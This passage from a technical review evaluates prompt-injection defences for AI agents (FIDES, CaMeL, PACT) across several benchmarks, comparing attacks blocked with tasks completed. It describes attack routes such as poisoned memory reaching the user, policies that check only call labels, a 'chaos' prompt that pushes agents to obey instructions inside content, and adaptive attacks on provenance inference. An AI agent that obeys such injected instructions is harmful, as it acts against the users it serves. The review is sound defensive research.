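The policies account for the fall from 152 successful attacks to zero, since even the basic planner reaches zero with them. Without policies, nothing prevents FIDES from opening a variable that holds hostile content and then acting on it, which explains the 21 successful attacks in the last row. The hidden variables matter mainly because they let the agent do more work while the policies are on.

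Costa and colleagues write that almost all attacks succeeded against the unprotected basic planner. That can't refer to all the pairings, because 152 is only about 24 percent of even the original 629. GPT-4o resisted most of these attacks without help.

### The work that FIDES completed

The next table gives the share of user tasks that GPT-4o completed when there was no attack. The last row is the unweighted average across the four workplaces.

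| Workplace | Basic, policies off | Basic, policies on | FIDES, policies off | FIDES, policies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 50.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 63.8% | 47.6% |
| Average | 84.3% | 41.9% | 60.6% | 50.0% |

With policies on, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than the basic planner's. In this average, the 16 banking tasks count as much as the 40 office tasks. If every task counts equally, the gain is about 11 points.

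Travel is the exception. The basic planner lost nothing there because many of the tasks use tools that the policies allow in an untrusted context, while GPT-4o had trouble using the variables correctly. The travel scores are also noisy. One task is worth 5 points, and the FIDES score without policies had a spread of 10 points either way over five runs.

The introduction to the FIDES paper reports that hiding data lowers utility by only 6.3 percent when the policies are off, while the table shows a drop of 23.7 points (84.3 minus 60.6). Both figures are correct, but the smaller one is for o1, which completed 84.0 percent of tasks with the basic planner and 77.6 percent with FIDES. The introduction doesn't name the model beside that figure. The better model clearly reduced the loss, and it also doubled FIDES's advantage over the basic planner under policies, to 16 points.

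In tests without attacks, moving from an unprotected agent to FIDES with its policies on lowered task completion from 84.3 to 50.0 percent with GPT-4o and from 84.0 to 60.8 percent with o1. Neither of the earlier figures measures this drop. The drop was smaller in tests with attacks, because attacks also distract an unprotected agent from the user's task. In those tests, GPT-4o completed 72.0 percent of tasks without protection and 50.2 percent with FIDES and its policies.

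Kolluri and colleagues object to this kind of comparison. They define TCR@k as the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k human approvals per task. They argue that earlier studies measured the protected agent at TCR@0, with no approvals, so every call that fails the policy is lost, but measured the unprotected agent as if a person had approved everything it did.

Their objection is fair for a company that already makes Ana approve every payment. That company should count the approvals the labels would remove. But if the agent currently pays invoices without asking anyone, the drop from 84 to 50 percent is a loss, and the company would have to add approvals to recover it.

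### Guesses, labels and policies behind the scores

Agents completed some of the tasks by lucky guesses. The team classified all the travel tasks as impossible for an agent that can't read untrusted data. With GPT-4o, the planner that couldn't open its variables still completed 43 percent of them. In some tasks it recommended the right hotel without having seen any ratings. In a banking task, it had to find the price of a New Year's gift and picked the only transaction dated 1 January. The benchmark also gives credit for some tasks in which the right response is to do nothing. With o1, the same planner completed only 2 percent of the travel tasks, much closer to the expected zero.

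The choice of labels also affected the results. Costa and colleagues marked exactly the attacked fields as untrusted, so hostile text never carried a trusted label. The zero in the attack table therefore doesn't show what happens when a company trusts the wrong field. The planner could still see fields that no attack used, such as the amounts and dates of bank transactions, and this helped it finish its work.

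In at least one case this labelling was stricter than a company would need. FIDES failed to return a password-reset link from the user's mailbox because the labels didn't distinguish genuine senders from strangers. Checking the sender's domain might have allowed FIDES to complete the task.

In the FIDES tests, the policies for 21 of the 27 tools that had one checked only the label on the call, not the labels on its arguments. AgentDojo seldom tests attacks that could exploit this gap. Only 85 of the 609 attacks in the ToolFence tests changed an argument without needing another tool, for example by planting an account number.

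Stricter policies would have closed the gap but blocked more legitimate calls, so the completion rates are for FIDES with one set of policies. Costa and colleagues also tuned the agent's instructions on the office tasks before testing it on all four workplaces, which may have raised its office score.

### PACT on five models

In 2026, Fan and colleagues ran PACT on AgentDojo with five models, alongside their own versions of FIDES and CaMeL. Unlike in their controlled tests, PACT had to infer the contracts and the source of each argument. They report percentages, but the table below uses counts because they are easier to interpret with only 27 attack tasks. Each cell shows the tasks completed out of 97, followed by the attacks resisted out of 27.

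| Model | No defence | Their FIDES | Their CaMeL | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20 / 25 | 19 / 24 | 11 / 27 | 18 / 27 |
| Qwen-plus | 59 / 24 | 58 / 23 | 29 / 27 | 44 / 27 |
| Qwen-max | 45 / 26 | 49 / 26 | 29 / 27 | 37 / 27 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 45 / 26 | 47 / 26 | 28 / 27 | 41 / 27 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58 / 24 | 54 / 24 | 30 / 27 | 45 / 27 |
| All five | 227 / 125 | 227 / 123 | 127 / 135 | 185 / 135 |

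The undefended agents already resisted 24 to 26 of the 27 attacks, so PACT could stop at most three more on each model. Across all five models, it stopped ten more attacks than the undefended agents did but completed 42 fewer tasks. PACT completed 58 more tasks than CaMeL and stopped the same number of attacks.

The table shows perfect security for PACT on every model, but the paper's text gives 96.3 percent, or 26 of 27, on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. The experiment on roles supports the text, because it lists 96.3 percent security alongside a completion rate of 18.6 percent, which is PACT's rate on Qwen-turbo. If the text is right, eight more attacks in total failed with PACT than with no defence.

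Differences this small could easily be due to chance. Under the Wilson method, which Fan and colleagues use for their confidence intervals, the interval for the true rate is 88 to 100 percent for a result of 27 out of 27, and 72 to 96 percent for 24 out of 27.

The FIDES column is a poor measure of how well FIDES works. The version tested completed as many tasks in total as the run with no defence and resisted two fewer attacks, so it seems to have intervened very little. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, FIDES with its policies blocked every attack but lost a lot of work.

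The CaMeL column also needs careful reading, because Fan and colleagues connected every defence to AgentDojo as a component of the benchmark's own agent pipeline, and it isn't clear how much of CaMeL's planner and interpreter remained. The table agrees with other work that such designs reduce the number of tasks completed. Kolluri and colleagues, citing the FIDES and CaMeL papers, put this loss at up to 30 percent on AgentDojo for deterministic defences.

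### Agent-SafetyBench and a week of use

PACT's advantage mostly disappears on the broader Agent-SafetyBench:

| Defence | Unsafe cases blocked, of 881 | Legitimate cases preserved, of 705 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 705 |
| Their FIDES | 634 (72.0%) | 297 (42.1%) |
| Their CaMeL | 690 (78.3%) | 201 (28.5%) |
| PACT | 658 (74.7%) | 277 (39.3%) |

PACT falls between the other two on both measures. It blocked 90 percent of the cases involving loss of property but only 48 percent of those involving misinformation, which argument rules aren't designed to catch. Its 65 percent block rate for data leaks is more disappointing, and may be low because its tags don't record permitted readers.

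The results in the first row look too tidy for a real model, which would refuse some unsafe requests and fail some legitimate ones. The test probably gave each defence calls chosen in advance. If so, it measures the defences' rules rather than how a working agent performs.

The CaMeL row also may not represent CaMeL faithfully. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) tests several defences on the same benchmark but leaves CaMeL out, explaining that its test setup couldn't reproduce CaMeL's interpreter and policies faithfully without replacing the core of the defence.

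Fan and colleagues also ran PACT for seven days on 280 calls to 15 tools. It blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls, and setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. The short setup time is encouraging, but the study is small, and the contrast with AgentDojo suggests that the results depend heavily on the workload, since a monitor has few chances to be wrong when an agent makes mostly routine calls.

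Comparing an argument's tag with the contract took under 272 microseconds in 99 percent of 100,000 trials, far less time than a query to a language model takes. This doesn't include working out the tag. PACT asks a language model about arguments whose source remains ambiguous, so those calls will take much longer. In FIDES, the delay comes from the quarantined model, because each question to it adds a turn to the conversation. Costa and colleagues say they didn't optimize for speed.

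### Tests by other teams

No independent team appears to have repeated the FIDES or PACT results with the original code, labels and policies. The closest to a repeat is a later study by Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom had also worked on FIDES. In that study, FIDES with o3-mini completed 50.1 percent of AgentDojo tasks without any approval, almost the same as the GPT-4o average. The survey by Wang and colleagues lists FIDES as not yet peer reviewed and CaMeL as peer reviewed.

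Outside teams have tested other versions of FIDES. Palumbo and colleagues implemented its policy in FORGE and completed a third of AgentDojo's tasks. *Data Leakage Prevention in Agentic Applications via Preemptive Hardening* (2026) compares its own defence with a modified FIDES. The paper reports that, without attacks, its defence and AgentDojo's built-in one both completed 100 percent of AgentDojo tasks, more than the unprotected GPT-4o agent did. The two teams probably used different models or counted different tasks, so their completion rates shouldn't be compared directly.

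Other researchers have made more use of CaMeL's code. *Evolution Under Fire* ran the official version with GPT-4o-mini on another benchmark, AgentDyn, and changed only the model's name in the code. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* ran CaMeL agents with no security policies, so its experiments test whether an attacker can change the plan but don't test the labels on the arguments.

There is also little evidence from adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and writes text to get around it. Fan and colleagues tried 25 such attacks in their controlled setting, and all failed. A real attacker would more likely target the step that infers where a value came from, because PACT inferred this correctly only about three-quarters of the time on real tools. In *A2M* (2026), an optimized attack on an agent with rules modelled on FIDES still achieved three of its goals 11 to 23 percent of the time,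 though the paper warns against applying this result to other setups.

### FIDES mechanisms on newer models

AgentDojo has become less useful for testing security as models have improved. Kravchenko and colleagues left it out of their tests of APPA because, they report, current frontier models resist all its standard attacks even without a defence. If no attacks succeed against an undefended agent, the test can't show whether a label system improves security.

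They used AgentThreatBench instead, and their results are the closest available to an outside test of FIDES on 2026 models. They built two configurations from the FIDES features in Microsoft Agent Framework. The first tracks labels and enforces policies, and the second adds hidden variables, the quarantined model and extra security instructions. They also ran each configuration with a "chaos" prompt that encourages the agent to follow instructions in the content it reads. Each cell gives the tasks completed, followed by the attacks that succeeded.

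| Model and prompt | Labels and policies | With hiding and quarantine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, standard | 55.8% / 0% | 26.7% / 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, standard | 72.5% / 0.8% | 65.8% / 3.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, standard | 70.8% / 0% | 40.0% / 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, chaos | 60.8% / 25.0% | 24.2% / 5.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, chaos | 74.2% / 30.0% | 74.2% / 25.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, chaos | 64.2% / 30.8% | 53.3% / 18.3% |

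The successful attacks in the middle column under the chaos prompt add up to 103, the same number that Kravchenko and colleagues trace to poisoned memory. All of them therefore went from the agent's stored memory to its answer to the user, a route the policy didn't cover. Adding a rule for that route might have stopped them but reduced the number of completed tasks.

The effect of hiding data is harder to dismiss. In the tests by Costa and colleagues, hidden variables helped the agent complete more work under policies, and o1 used them better than GPT-4o did. Here they lowered completion in five of the six rows, and by more than half with GPT-5.6 Luna. This may be partly because the looser policy left the first configuration with few restrictions for the variables to relieve. The team that chose these policies was also promoting a rival design. Even so, the results are a reason not to assume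 that newer models will complete nearly as much work with hidden variables as without them.

None of these tests includes a model released in the autumn of 2026. No benchmark that Wang and colleagues catalogued evaluates the complete chain of provenance. For Ana's payment, such a test would have to follow the account number from the invoice or vendor record, through the agent's memory and any intermediate tools, to the argument in `pay_invoice`. It would then have to check whether the label was still correct when the decision point read it.
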